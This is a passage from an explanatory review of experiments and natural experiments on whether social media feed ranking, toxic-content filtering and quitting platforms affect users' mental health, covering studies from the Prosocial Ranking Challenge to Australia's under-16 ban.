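The share of videos that promoted eating disorders varied widely between participants. It was no more than 0.3% for half of them and 20% for one, although that person can have received at most about 780 videos in the month. A few users may therefore have feeds like those in the audits, but a sample of 42 is too small to estimate how many.

### Whether symptoms get worse

The audits provide good evidence that feeds adapt to what an account watches, but they used scripted accounts, so they cannot show whether feeds worsen users' symptoms. Griffiths and colleagues measured symptoms in their participants. People who received more recovery videos, or more videos promoting eating disorders, did not have significantly more or less severe eating disorders than the others.

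This is weak evidence that the videos are harmless. With 42 people, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.41, about three times as large as the one Kelly and Sharot found between negative browsing and symptoms. All the participants already had an eating disorder, so the study could not test whether such videos help cause one. An effect could also be hidden if people who were recovering watched more recovery videos while people who were getting worse received more of the harmful ones that came with them.

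A 2026 study used EEG (recordings of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp) to study depressive symptoms and personalised videos. The Russian newspaper Izvestia describes it in Баюшкина (2026), *Ученые объяснили феномен ухудшения настроения из-за алгоритмов социальных сетей* ("Scientists explain why social media algorithms worsen mood"). People with more depressive symptoms saw more negative content about relationships, and their brains responded to it differently than to generally popular videos.

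The article presents this as evidence that recommendations can intensify a low mood as well as reflect it. Selection would explain the first finding equally well. The second suggests that such videos have particular significance for these viewers, but a different brain response does not show that their mood worsened. Someone might respond strongly to a video because it upsets them, comforts them or is about their own situation.

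## Experiments that change the feed

To find out whether a feed makes people feel worse, researchers have to change the feeds of randomly chosen participants and ask all participants how they feel. Several teams have done this with browser extensions, which work without the platform's cooperation.

### How a browser extension alters a feed

A browser extension is a small program that people add to their web browser. When someone opens Facebook, an extension can intercept the posts sent by the company's servers before they reach the screen. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes an extension that sends the text of the first few dozen posts to the researchers' server. Software there scores the posts and returns a new list, which may have a different order, leave some posts out or include others from elsewhere.

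The researchers decide at random which kind of list each person gets. In this experiment the control group's posts also went to the server, which sent them back unchanged after the same half-second delay. Otherwise, people with a new ranker might have been unhappier because their feeds were slow. Everyone also kept their usual feed for at least the first two weeks, so the researchers had a record of their normal behaviour.

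A simpler kind of extension lets the page load and then hides certain posts. The posts below move up to fill the gap, so the user sees no sign that anything is missing.

Either kind works on top of the platform's ranker. Facebook still chooses which few dozen posts to send, and the extension can only rearrange those, hide them or add to them. These experiments therefore compare engagement-based ranking with an edited version of it. They also don't change the feed in phone apps, where people do most of their scrolling.

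### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray and colleagues held a competition for feed-ranking algorithms that might make people less hostile to their political opponents. They tested three of the entries and two algorithms of their own on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025, around the American presidential election. Of the 9,386 adults in the study, roughly 2,700 kept the platforms' own ranking, and between 1,300 and 1,450 used each of the five new algorithms.

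Participants answered the WHO-5 questions when they joined, in the week before the election and again in January. For each platform, they also reported whether in the past two weeks they had made a meaningful connection there, learned something useful, had an experience that affected them negatively, or seen something they considered bad for the world. The researchers combined these four answers into an index of experience.

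The table shows each ranker's effect in standard deviations (SDs), and a minus sign means a worse result. The 95% confidence interval in brackets is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. Each interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times its published standard error.

| Ranker | Change to the feed | Wellbeing | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion and curiosity | −0.006 (−0.061 to +0.049) | −0.025 (−0.062 to +0.012) |
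| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and outrage | +0.003 (−0.050 to +0.056) | −0.016 (−0.053 to +0.021) |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | +0.013 (−0.042 to +0.068) | −0.064 (−0.097 to −0.031) |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.013 (−0.068 to +0.042) | −0.010 (−0.045 to +0.025) |
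| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets | −0.016 (−0.071 to +0.039) | −0.068 (−0.103 to −0.033) |
| All five together | | −0.003 (−0.040 to +0.034) | −0.038 (−0.062 to −0.014) |

### How large an effect on wellbeing could the trial have missed?

None of the rankers changed wellbeing significantly. For the five together, the interval rules out an average improvement of more than about 0.03 SD and an average decline of more than 0.04 SD. Using the standard deviation from the German norms, 0.04 SD is about 0.9 points on the 100-point WHO-5 scale. This conversion is rough, partly because the survey left out one of the usual six answers, "less than half of the time". For a single ranker, changes of up to about 0.07 SD remain possible.

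The trial was large enough to detect small effects. Stray and colleagues found a drop of 0.027 SD in affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other.

The small estimates are weaker evidence because the extension changed only a small part of what many participants saw on social media. Participants spent an average of about 8.5 minutes a day on the three sites in the browser, while half of them said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media. For someone who spends 90 minutes, the extension would have altered less than a tenth of the total. If a ranker that controlled everything this person saw would lower their wellbeing by 0.3 SD, and the effect is proportional to time, the extension would lower it by about 0.03 SD, which the trial could not distinguish from zero.

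Participants had also used the new rankers for at most about four months when they last reported their wellbeing, since the rankers started between 6 September and 21 October and the final survey was in mid-January. The estimate includes answers from the pre-election survey, when Add News had been running on Facebook for only one or two weeks. About half of the participants answered at least one of the two later surveys, and this rate was similar in every group.

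### Why adding news made the experience worse

Add News and Challenging Stereotypes were the only feed changes that significantly worsened the experience index. The index combines good and bad experiences, so a worse score could mean fewer good experiences or more bad ones.

News may be unpleasant to read. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's summary for the public, suggests that seeing more news about the other party may be "kind of a downer". It adds that the rankers had not gone through the rounds of user testing a company would normally do. The paper also suggests that the new posts may have pushed out posts that people valued. That explanation is less convincing, because Add News deleted nothing, and Diverse Approval replaced many political posts without a clear drop in the index.

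Add News is the closest of the five to a test of whether more news lowers wellbeing, but it was a mild one. It added posts on topics similar to those already in a person's feed, regardless of tone, and these made up no more than 15% of the day's posts. If 47% of them were negative, as in the sample of news posts that Knutson and colleagues analysed, the negative share of the feed would have risen by at most 7 percentage points. In the covid news experiments, reading only bad news lowered positive feelings by about 0.4 SD. At that rate, Add News would lower them by at most 0.07 × 0.4 = 0.03 SD. The interval for Add News includes both that drop and zero.

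The extension also placed occasional questions in the feed. One asked whether reading the platform that day had made the person feel angry, sad or disgusted. The researchers found no significant effect, but few people answered and the estimate was very imprecise.

### Hiding toxic posts for six weeks

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, who also worked on the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, published the results of the mental health trial with three co-authors in July 2026. Their extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit. It scored toxicity the same way as the extension in the earlier trial of hiding toxic content, but used a threshold of 33% instead of 30%.

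The researchers assigned 60% of participants to have toxic content hidden. For half of that group, they also hid some posts portraying people as inferior or as outsiders. Another 20% had posts hidden at random, and the remaining 20% kept their normal feed. Recruitment adverts described the study only as a paid chance to improve one's social media experience. One wave ran during the 2024 election campaign and the other from May to September 2025.

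The filter reduced the toxic share of what people saw from 7.75% to 0.05%. But after six weeks, the people with filtered feeds had more symptoms of depression and anxiety, relative to where they had started, than the two control groups.

| Outcome | Effect of hiding toxic content | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Depression and anxiety symptoms combined | +0.15 SD | +0.05 to +0.25 |
| PHQ-8 | +0.88 points | +0.28 to +1.49 |
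| GAD-7 | +0.74 points | +0.19 to +1.30 |
| Loneliness | +0.34 SD | +0.12 to +0.56 |
| Anger | −0.03 SD | −0.29 to +0.23 |

According to the abstract, the share of people with at least moderate symptoms on either questionnaire rose by 12 percentage points. This figure depends on a lower cut-off for depression than usual. The researchers rescaled the PHQ-8 to the range of the nine-question version, so a PHQ-8 score of 9 was enough to count as moderate. With the usual cut-off of 10, the increase was 9 percentage points, still statistically significant.

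Hiding posts at random did not significantly change symptoms, which were 0.08 SD lower than with no hiding (interval from 0.24 SD lower to 0.08 SD higher). This makes it unlikely that missing posts or broken conversations were enough to cause the harm. The comparison is imperfect because random hiding removed 6% of content and the toxicity filters removed 8%.

The researchers also checked other explanations. Participants with filtered feeds were no more likely than the others to say that their social media experience had changed, so they probably had not guessed what the extension did. They also did not report switching to their phones, where they would have seen unfiltered posts. In a follow-up survey after twelve weeks, the estimated effect was still 0.13 SD, though less precise.

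### The social connection explanation

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and co-authors suggest that toxic posts also tell people what their friends and political allies care about. Suppose a woman's cousin and an old classmate are having a rude argument about a school closure. The filter hides the insults, but she also doesn't learn that they are arguing, or that anyone else is upset about the school. She might feel less involved in what is going on around her.

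Apart from the increase in loneliness, the main support comes from differences between users. The estimated effect on symptoms was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary personal accounts. The estimate was 0.17 SD for people who mainly used Facebook and 0.21 SD for those who mainly used X, but only 0.01 SD for those who mainly used Reddit, which is organised more around topics than friends. The effect was also larger for Democrats and Republicans than for independents. Among toxic political posts that clearly favoured one party, most favoured the user's own.

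The loneliness result is weaker than it looks in the table. It comes from 342 survey answers, two each from 171 people, all in the second wave. The researchers added the questions after they had seen the unexpected rise in symptoms in the first wave. They registered this change before collecting the answers, so the second wave was a fair test of the idea. But a programming mistake left out one of the scale's three questions, the one about feeling isolated.

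People in the first wave answered the loneliness questions only at the twelve-week follow-up. Those with filtered feeds scored 0.07 SD higher (interval −0.16 to 0.30). Yet the effect on symptoms was similar in both waves. If loneliness caused the symptoms, it should have risen clearly in both waves, although the two loneliness estimates are too imprecise to show that they differ. Symptoms of depression may also make people lonelier, so a rise in both loneliness and symptoms does not show which came first.

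A further problem is that people with more toxic feeds were not harmed more, even though the filter removed more from their feeds and so should have deprived them of more social information. For each additional SD of toxic content in a person's early feed, the estimated effect on symptoms was 0.02 SD smaller, with an interval from about 0.08 smaller to 0.04 larger. Whose posts disappear may matter more than how many. The researchers could only guess at this because they did not know who was friends with whom. They counted an author as a peer if the account appeared in just one participant's feed, was unverified and got few likes, but many strangers would also meet those criteria.

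Politics cannot explain much of the result on Facebook, where only about 9% of the toxic posts that Democrats and Republicans saw were political. On X the figure was 25% for Democrats and 34% for Republicans.

### Weighing the toxicity result against the null results

The researchers had aimed for about 2,578 participants but enrolled 1,394, of whom 664 had used the extension and completed the six-week survey. Dropout was similar with and without the filter. The analysis registered in advance gave a slightly smaller but still statistically significant effect of 0.12 to 0.14 SD, depending on who was included.

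Small trials tend to overestimate the effects they detect. Here an estimate had to reach about 0.10 SD to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, a trial of this size would find a significant increase only about one time in six, and the estimate would then be at least twice the true effect. The true effect could well be much smaller than 0.15 SD, though this does not mean that it is zero.

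The toxicity trial is most comparable to the test of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge ranker that moved toxic posts down. The ranker's interval rules out a decline in wellbeing larger than 0.05 SD, while the toxicity trial's interval rules out a rise in symptoms smaller than 0.05 SD. If the two trials had tested the same thing, only an effect close to 0.05 SD would fit both, and chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap between their estimates.

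But the two trials differ in ways that could affect their results. One moved posts down the feed, where participants could still scroll to them, while the other hid posts altogether. If the social connection explanation is right, hiding should do more harm. The trials also used different questionnaires, and the toxicity trial probably affected more of what its participants saw, since they reported doing over 60% of their Facebook, X and Reddit use on a computer.

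The size of the result is more surprising because the filter worked only in the browser on computers, where it hid about one post in twelve. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and co-authors compare the result with a trial in which access to a mindfulness app reduced symptoms of anxiety, depression and stress by 0.46 SD after four weeks. By that comparison, the harm from hiding a small part of a feed would be a third as large as the app's benefit.

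The earlier trial of hiding toxic posts found no significant effect on wellbeing, but it was too small to be conclusive. Together, these trials give little reason to expect that hiding toxic posts improves the mental health of the people who would have read them. Whether it makes their mental health worse will remain doubtful until a larger trial repeats the result. None of the trials measured the effect on the people whom toxic posts attack, who might benefit most if platforms removed such posts for everyone.

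### Anger and sadness while scrolling

Hiding hostile posts might improve mood in the moment even if it does not reduce symptoms. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-day trial in which an extension moved posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to political opponents up or down people's feeds on X. People reported how they felt in short surveys in the feed. The table shows how their ratings changed, in points on the survey's scale, with 95% intervals.

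| Feeling | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts moved up |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | −4.65 (−7.24 to −2.06) | +4.89 (+1.86 to +7.91) |
| Sadness | −3.28 (−5.96 to −0.60) | +4.61 (+1.30 to +7.92) |
| Excitement | +1.39 (−1.94 to +4.73) | +0.23 (−3.37 to +3.83) |
| Calm | +2.56 (−0.47 to +5.60) | −2.76 (−6.08 to +0.57) |

This is good evidence that exposure affects mood. The researchers randomized the changes to the order of posts, and opposite changes to the feed led to opposite changes in both anger and sadness. Excitement and calm showed no clear change.

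In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, sadness changed nearly as much as anger when people saw more hostile political posts. In the audit by Milli and colleagues, Twitter's ranking increased readers' anger much more than their sadness. The results may differ because Milli and colleagues compared everything the ranker selected, including amusing and pleasant tweets, while Piccardi and colleagues moved only hostile political posts.

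These results may be compatible with the toxicity trial, in which filtering made people feel worse. A person can be less angry while scrolling and still have more symptoms over two weeks, for instance because they feel left out. The toxicity trial measured anger and found no change, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate drop. Measuring both momentary mood and symptoms in the same people would show whether the two diverge. The results may also differ because Piccardi and colleagues moved only politically hostile posts, while most of the toxic posts in the other trial, at least on Facebook, were not about politics.

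### Ranked against chronological feeds

None of the extension trials turned engagement-based ranking off. Two large experiments did, by assigning people to a chronological feed.

The first, by Guess and colleagues (2023), took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election campaign, with Meta's cooperation. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that people with chronological feeds saw substantially different political content and used the platforms less, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Its account of the experiment gives no result for wellbeing.

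Gauthier and colleagues' own experiment did measure wellbeing. In summer 2023 they randomly assigned active X users in the United States to the ranked "For you" feed or the chronological "Following" feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The 4,965 people who completed the study answered questions about their satisfaction with life before and after. Participants set their assigned feed within X, so the change was not limited to computers with a browser extension.

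The results depend on which feed people used before, because switching to a ranked feed may not have exactly the opposite effect of leaving one. The approximate intervals in the table were calculated from the published P values.

| Previous feed | People | Change of feed | Effect on wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked | 3,759 | To chronological | −0.01 SD (−0.05 to +0.03) |
| Chronological | 1,206 | To ranked | −0.03 SD (−0.10 to +0.04) |

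Neither change had a significant effect. For people who were used to the ranked feed, X's default, the interval for turning it off excludes an average improvement of more than about 0.03 SD. The result for turning it on is less precise and does not rule out a harmful effect of up to 0.10 SD. About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, so the effect of using the assigned feed might be slightly larger.

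This is the most direct evidence so far on whether X's ranking lowers wellbeing, and it suggests that the average effect over seven weeks is small. However, questions about life satisfaction may not pick up the kind of short-lived anger that Milli and colleagues found.

In this experiment, run on X in 2023, engagement-based ranking also showed people less news from news outlets. Some participants installed an extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. News organisations wrote 27% of the posts in the chronological feed but 11% of those in the ranked one. Posts by entertainment accounts rose from 42% to 52%, and posts by political activists from 22% to 27%. Gauthier and colleagues did not rate the tone of the posts, so the ranked feed could still have been more negative, for example if activists wrote angrily about the same events.

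Turning a ranker off may also fail to undo its earlier effects. People who moved to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative political activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds. Gauthier and colleagues think this helps explain why turning the ranking on shifted people's political opinions but turning it off did not shift them back. The same could happen with mood. If a ranker has led someone to follow twenty accounts that post grim news, a chronological feed will keep showing that news until the person unfollows them.

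### People and content that the trials left out

Participants in these trials were mostly well past their teens, with an average age of about 41 in the toxicity trial and 50 in the X trial. Results for a 50-year-old who reads about politics on X may not apply to a 15-year-old on TikTok, whose feed is mainly video and whose friends use the same app.

The extension trials also selected people who use social media on a computer and were willing to let researchers record what they saw there. For the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, survey companies screened more than 250,000 people to find the final sample. People who scroll on a phone in bed late at night would probably not have qualified, although disrupting sleep is one of the more plausible ways a feed could affect health.

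The rankers and filters dealt with political hostility, rudeness and news. None of these trials hid or added posts about depression, self-harm, dieting or appearance, the subjects that young people and clinicians worry about most, so they could not have shown whether such posts worsen symptoms. The woman who watches videos about heartbreak after a break-up would have seen nearly the same videos under any of the five new rankers.

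Each trial also changed the feeds of a few thousand people at most, while their friends and the publishers they follow carried on as before. If a whole platform ranked posts differently, publishers would have a reason to write differently, so Stray and colleagues expect a larger reduction in polarisation. Loneliness could depend even more on how many people's feeds change. A person whose feed alone hides an argument may feel left out when everyone else is talking about it. If the platform hid the argument from everyone, there might be no conversation to miss, and the harm in the toxicity trial could disappear. But people might also feel that the whole platform had gone quiet. A trial could test this by assigning entire groups of friends to the same feed.

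These averages could hide large effects on a few people. An improvement of 0.5 SD for one user in twenty, with no change for the rest, would fit within the interval for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Stray and colleagues report separate results by party, race and gender, but not by how people felt at the start. In the toxicity trial, the estimated harm was 0.05 SD among the quarter of participants with the fewest initial symptoms and 0.22 SD among the quarter with the most. With fewer than 170 people in each quarter, that difference could easily be due to chance.

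## Evidence from new platforms, new feeds and people who quit

In 2016, Instagram replaced its chronological feed with a ranked one for all users. A change like this reaches teenagers on their phones, whom the randomised feed experiments mostly left out, and reaches their friends at the same time. But Instagram didn't assign the new feed at random, so researchers have to find a comparison group afterwards.

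### Instagram's switch to a ranked feed

Mandile (2025), in *The Dark Side of Social Media*, used Instagram's switch to a ranked feed to estimate the feed's effect on mental health. The data come from the Longitudinal Internet Studies for the Social Sciences, a Dutch panel study that surveys the same people repeatedly. Mandile used difference-in-differences to compare people with an Instagram account to people with accounts only on other social platforms. After the switch, the mental health of teenagers on Instagram worsened relative to that of the comparison group.

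Mandile found that neither a fall in stigma nor a greater readiness to report problems could explain the result. Teenagers who had become more willing to admit to problems, for instance because they saw other people discussing theirs on Instagram, would have given questionnaire answers that looked worse even if they felt the same as before.

Mandile's evidence suggests that the cause was social comparison, or judging oneself against other people. Suppose a girl follows 200 classmates and acquaintances. A chronological feed shows her a blurry picture of somebody's lunch between two party photos. A ranker that predicts likes would probably drop the lunch and move the best party and holiday photos to the top, so she would mostly see other people at their happiest and best dressed. None of these posts is negative, and software that scored their emotional tone would rate the ranked feed as more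 cheerful than the chronological one. If Mandile is right, a ranker can make some people feel worse without showing them any more bad news.

Difference-in-differences assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the new feed, and following the same people doesn't guarantee this. Suppose that mental health scores fell by 4 points among girls and by 1 point among boys over this period, for reasons unrelated to Instagram. If girls made up 70% of the Instagram group and 40% of the comparison group, the averages would fall by 3.1 and 2.2 points, and researchers using this method would wrongly attribute the 0.9-point gap to the ranked feed. Comparing girls only with girls would solve this problem, but researchers can't do the same for differences that the survey didn't record.

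In August 2016 Instagram also launched Stories, which are photos and videos that disappear after 24 hours. Stories gave teenagers a new reason to check the app several times a day and showed them more of other people's parties. A comparison of mental health before and after 2016 therefore includes the effects of both Stories and the ranked feed.

People in the comparison group had ranked feeds too. Facebook had been ranking posts for years, but that doesn't undermine the comparison, because the method only requires the group's feeds to stay roughly the same. Twitter is more of a problem because it switched to a ranked feed in March 2016. If ranking is harmful, some of the comparison group would have been harmed in the same way at about the same time, and the estimate for Instagram would be too low.

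A panel that represents the whole population also has far fewer teenagers than adults. For example, a simple comparison of 150 teenagers who use Instagram with 150 who don't would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.32 SD. Adjusting for their earlier answers would help detect smaller effects, but a study of that size would still usually miss effects as small as those in the feed experiments.

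Gauthier and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear effect on life satisfaction when they moved X users between ranked and chronological feeds. Both results could be right, because a feed full of politics gives middle-aged X users less reason to compare their looks or social lives with their friends'. Instagram also changed everyone's feed at once, which gave teenagers a new reason to post the kind of photo the ranker would promote.

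### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Social comparison can happen without a ranked feed. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other American colleges in stages over the next two years. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) used its arrival dates and surveys of students' mental health to compare colleges that had Facebook with colleges that did not yet have it.

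Students' mental health worsened by 0.085 SD after Facebook arrived, and more of them reported that poor mental health had harmed their academic work. According to ParentData, there was no such trend beforehand, and the effect lasted for about the full five semesters that the researchers studied. The decline in mental health was about 20% as large as the effect other studies have found for losing a job.

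Facebook had no news feed at the time. Students browsed one another's profiles, so engagement-based ranking can't have caused the harm. Braghieri and colleagues attribute it to unfavourable social comparisons. A student who felt duller than her classmates after browsing their profiles would probably have felt much the same after seeing a chronological list of their photos. Mandile's result suggests that ranking can make such comparisons worse, but when a study finds harm from a platform with a ranked feed, the ranking isn't necessarily the cause.

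Colleges didn't get Facebook in random order, since it started at Harvard and reached other selective colleges early. The lack of a trend before Facebook arrived makes it less likely that this order explains the result. It is less clear how far the result applies to today's platforms, because Facebook then had less than a hundredth of its later users, and they were college students rather than 13-year-olds with phones.

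The blog post *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) objects to a newspaper headline that called the broader evidence on screens and mental health overwhelming. It cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once wrote that disbelief was "not an option" about studies of social priming. Other researchers later failed to reproduce many of those studies.

### Paying people to quit

Researchers can create a comparison group by paying randomly chosen users to leave a platform. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the two largest trials of this kind, run before the 2020 American presidential election. The team included Meta employees, but the outside academics had the final say over the analysis and text, and Meta could not block publication.

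The trials included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered 27% of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off it for just the first week. Because both groups were offered money to quit, it was harder for participants to work out what the researchers were comparing.

Afterwards, participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. The table shows how much better participants felt if they had stayed away longer. The intervals in brackets are approximations calculated from the published results.

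| Outcome | Without Facebook | Without Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| All three feelings combined | 0.060 SD (0.03 to 0.09) | 0.041 SD (0.01 to 0.07) |
| More happiness | 0.064 SD | 0.044 SD |
| Less depression | 0.039 SD | 0.026 SD |
| Less anxiety | 0.028 SD | 0.024 SD |

These effects are small. Quitting Facebook would move a typical user from the 50th percentile for emotional state to about the 52nd. Averaged over both platforms and all three feelings, the improvement is equivalent to about four people in a hundred moving up one step on the answer scale, such as from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". Psychological programmes such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness improve wellbeing by an average of 0.27 SD, over four times as much as quitting Facebook did. The evidence for Instagram is weaker than for Facebook, because its effect was no longer statistically significant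 once the researchers corrected for testing dozens of political outcomes in the same trials.

Smaller trials have tended to find larger effects. In one published in 2020 by a team that included Allcott and Gentzkow, four weeks without Facebook improved wellbeing by 0.09 SD. Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier trials in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The trials' estimates ranged from 0.02 SD, among 151 people, to 0.47 SD, among 140, with a weighted average of 0.11 SD.

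People who quit one app mostly spent the time on others. Among participants who let the researchers track their phones, those who left Facebook used it for 37 fewer minutes a day, but their total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes. Those who left Instagram used it for 20 fewer minutes, and their total time on apps didn't clearly change. Twitter, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and web browsers each gained a few minutes.

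If the improvement among people who left Instagram was real, it can't have come from less screen time. Something about Instagram must have been slightly worse for them than what they did on their phones instead. But much of that also involved ranked feeds, so the trials can't show whether ranking caused the harm. If all ranked feeds are about equally bad, the trials would have missed most of the harm.

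The trials don't point to political news as the cause either. The benefit of quitting was somewhat larger among people who were more active in politics, but the difference was not statistically significant. On Facebook, the benefit also did not depend on how many political and civic pages people followed. Only about 6% of what people viewed on Facebook in 2020 was about politics, although other kinds of bad news could have affected them.

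Leaving Facebook helped people over 35 more than younger people, while leaving Instagram helped women aged 18 to 24 most, by 0.111 SD (interval roughly 0.04 to 0.18). No other group of Instagram users improved by even half as much. This fits Mandile's finding about teenagers, although nobody under 18 took part. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the differences among the four groups of Instagram users fell just short of statistical significance.

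Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the trials. Those willing to give up Facebook for $25 a week may enjoy it less than other users, so quitting may help them more than it would help the average user. Participants also knew they had quit, so those who believe social media is bad for people might report feeling better for that reason alone.

### Research inside Meta

Meta has also studied how its platforms affect users, though much of this work became public only through leaks and lawsuits. In March 2021, Mark Zuckerberg told a congressional hearing that using social apps to connect with other people could benefit mental health. Northeastern University's *Why does Instagram have a negative effect on teenagers' mental health?* quotes an internal presentation from a year before the hearing, in which the company's researchers reported that 32% of teenage girls said Instagram made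 them feel worse when they already felt bad about their bodies.

The question was about times when the girls already felt bad, so the figure doesn't mean that Instagram gave a third of girls a poor body image. The girls also had to judge the cause of their own feelings, and they couldn't know how they would have felt without the app. Still, many of them thought that Instagram made a low mood worse, as did some of the young people Winstone and colleagues interviewed.

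In court filings, American school districts suing Meta have described another internal study, a 2020 project called Mercury. People in the study who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. According to the filings, Meta then ended the project instead of publishing the result, and its staff argued that bad press about the company had influenced the answers. A Meta spokesman replied that the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed.

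The filings present one side of a legal dispute, but the result is unsurprising, since the published trials also found that people felt better after quitting. The objection about bad press is also reasonable, and it applies to any trial in which participants know they have quit. It is one reason Allcott and colleagues asked their comparison group to quit for a week as well.

### One person quitting and everyone quitting

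Researchers disagree about what the small effects in these trials imply. Some argue that if social media had caused a large part of the decline in teenagers' mental health, people who quit should improve much more than they do. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Is social media the villain or a scapegoat?*, none of the meta-analyses, which combine results from many studies, points to a large negative effect on wellbeing.

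Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, replies that the trials measure something else. They test what happens when one person leaves and nearly all of that person's friends stay. The claim about teenagers concerns what happened when almost everyone joined. For a teenager called Alice, the two effects of quitting are:

individual effect = Alice's score if only she quits − her score if nobody quits

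group effect = Alice's score if everybody quits − her score if nobody quits

Suppose Alice's depression score is 10 when everybody uses social media, 9.5 if she alone quits and 7 if the whole school does. The individual effect is −0.5 points and the group effect is −3 points. A trial that randomly assigns individuals measures the individual effect, however many people take part. The two effects could have opposite signs. If Alice alone quits and misses her friends' plans, her score might rise to 10.5, and a trial would suggest that social media was good for her.

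Felton describes several ways other people's social media use could affect Alice after she quits. Her friends may show her posts on their own phones. They may have become more anxious, and their anxiety may spread to her in conversation. They may also meet in person less often, so she has nobody to see when she logs off. News organisations may publish more negative stories because those spread well on social media, and Alice will read these wherever she gets her news. A trial that removes only Alice's feed would not remove any such effects.

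Felton adds that quitting may not reverse the effects of joining. Someone who learned at 13 to compare herself constantly with other girls will probably not lose the habit during three weeks away at 16. The trials are also short and can reduce use by only a little. American teenagers spend nearly five hours a day on social media, including about two hours on YouTube, according to a chapter by Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch in the World Happiness Report (2026). Adults in the Instagram trial cut their use of the app by about 20 minutes a day and spent that time on other apps.

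Haidt and Rausch separate two questions that people often confuse: whether ordinary use of social media is safe for teenagers, and whether its spread explains the decline in their mental health since the early 2010s. They argue that ordinary use is unsafe and that the harm is large enough to help explain the decline. Felton does not fully endorse this explanation, because economic conditions have plausibly harmed teenagers too and nobody has a reliable method for dividing a national trend between its causes.

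Felton's argument shows only that large group effects could exist despite small effects in trials. Facebook's arrival at colleges offers a rough check, because it affected whole campuses at once. As Felton would expect, the harm was larger than the benefit of quitting Facebook in 2020, by about 40%, but at 0.085 SD it was still small. The comparison may understate the group effect of today's platforms, since students in 2004 had no smartphones and much less to look at on Facebook.

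Another study of whole areas suggests a much larger effect. The abstract of Elaine Guo's *Social media and female mental health* (2022) reports that high-speed wireless internet raised severe mental health conditions among teenage girls by 90% relative to boys during the years when image-based social media came to dominate teenagers' time online. It found no effect on health conditions that social media could not plausibly cause. However, faster internet also brings video, games and messaging, and the result depends on boys being a fair comparison for girls. The figure concerns severe conditions, so it can't be compared directly with an average change in mood.

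The most direct test is to randomly assign whole groups. Felton cites a 2026 trial by Kuipers, Irvani and Mujani that did this and found suggestive evidence of larger effects per person. But only about 33% of the other people in each group deactivated their accounts, so the trial fell far short of testing what happens when everybody leaves.

Getting whole groups to quit is difficult. Teenagers may stay on a platform mainly because their friends are there, even if many of them would prefer that nobody used it. Economists call this a product market trap, and Brookings' *Product market traps in social media* (2026) examines the evidence for it and what governments could do. Such a trap makes people's use of an app a poor guide to what it is worth to them, even when they aren't scrolling impulsively, but it doesn't by itself show that the app makes them depressed.

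Australia has provided a national test. Since 10 December 2025, technology companies there have faced large fines if they fail to keep under-16s from having social media accounts. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Stanford's Social Media Lab is working with the government to evaluate the effects. But a May 2026 research brief from the Becker Friedman Institute reports that only about one in four 14- and 15-year-olds complied, and that two-thirds would have to comply before young teenagers found complying worthwhile.

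Low compliance makes any result hard to interpret. Suppose mental health would improve by 0.3 SD if everybody under 16 left social media. If a quarter leave and the benefit is proportional, the average improvement is 0.075 SD, about as small as in the trials of individuals. It could be even smaller, because those who left would be cut off from friends who stayed. A disappointing result from Australia would therefore be weak evidence of what would happen if teenagers left together.

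Makarin and Mandile (2025), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, take a firmer view of the evidence as a whole, concluding that causal research consistently finds social media harmful across platforms, methods and periods. They also warn regulators that people get a great deal of value from it. Each is an author of one of the main studies they draw on. Most of these studies do find harm, but they disagree about the size of the effect, and only Mandile's looks at what happened when a platform introduced ranking.

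### Following teenagers over time

Other researchers have followed teenagers for months or years without changing anything about their social media use. These longitudinal studies ask whether heavy use comes before depression or after it. A common approach is to estimate two equations from repeated surveys:

symptoms next year = *a* × symptoms this year + *b* × use this year

use next year = *c* × use this year + *d* × symptoms this year

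A positive *b* means that heavier users later have more symptoms than lighter users who started at the same level, which suggests an exposure effect. A positive *d* suggests selection. If both are positive, there may be a feedback loop, but a common cause, such as bullying at school, could also make both positive.

The psychologist Candice Odgers argues that the longitudinal evidence mainly supports selection, meaning that young people who already have mental health problems use these platforms more, or use them differently. *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression*, a reply on the website After Babel, cites three studies in which heavy use came before depression and discusses the limitations of this kind of research.

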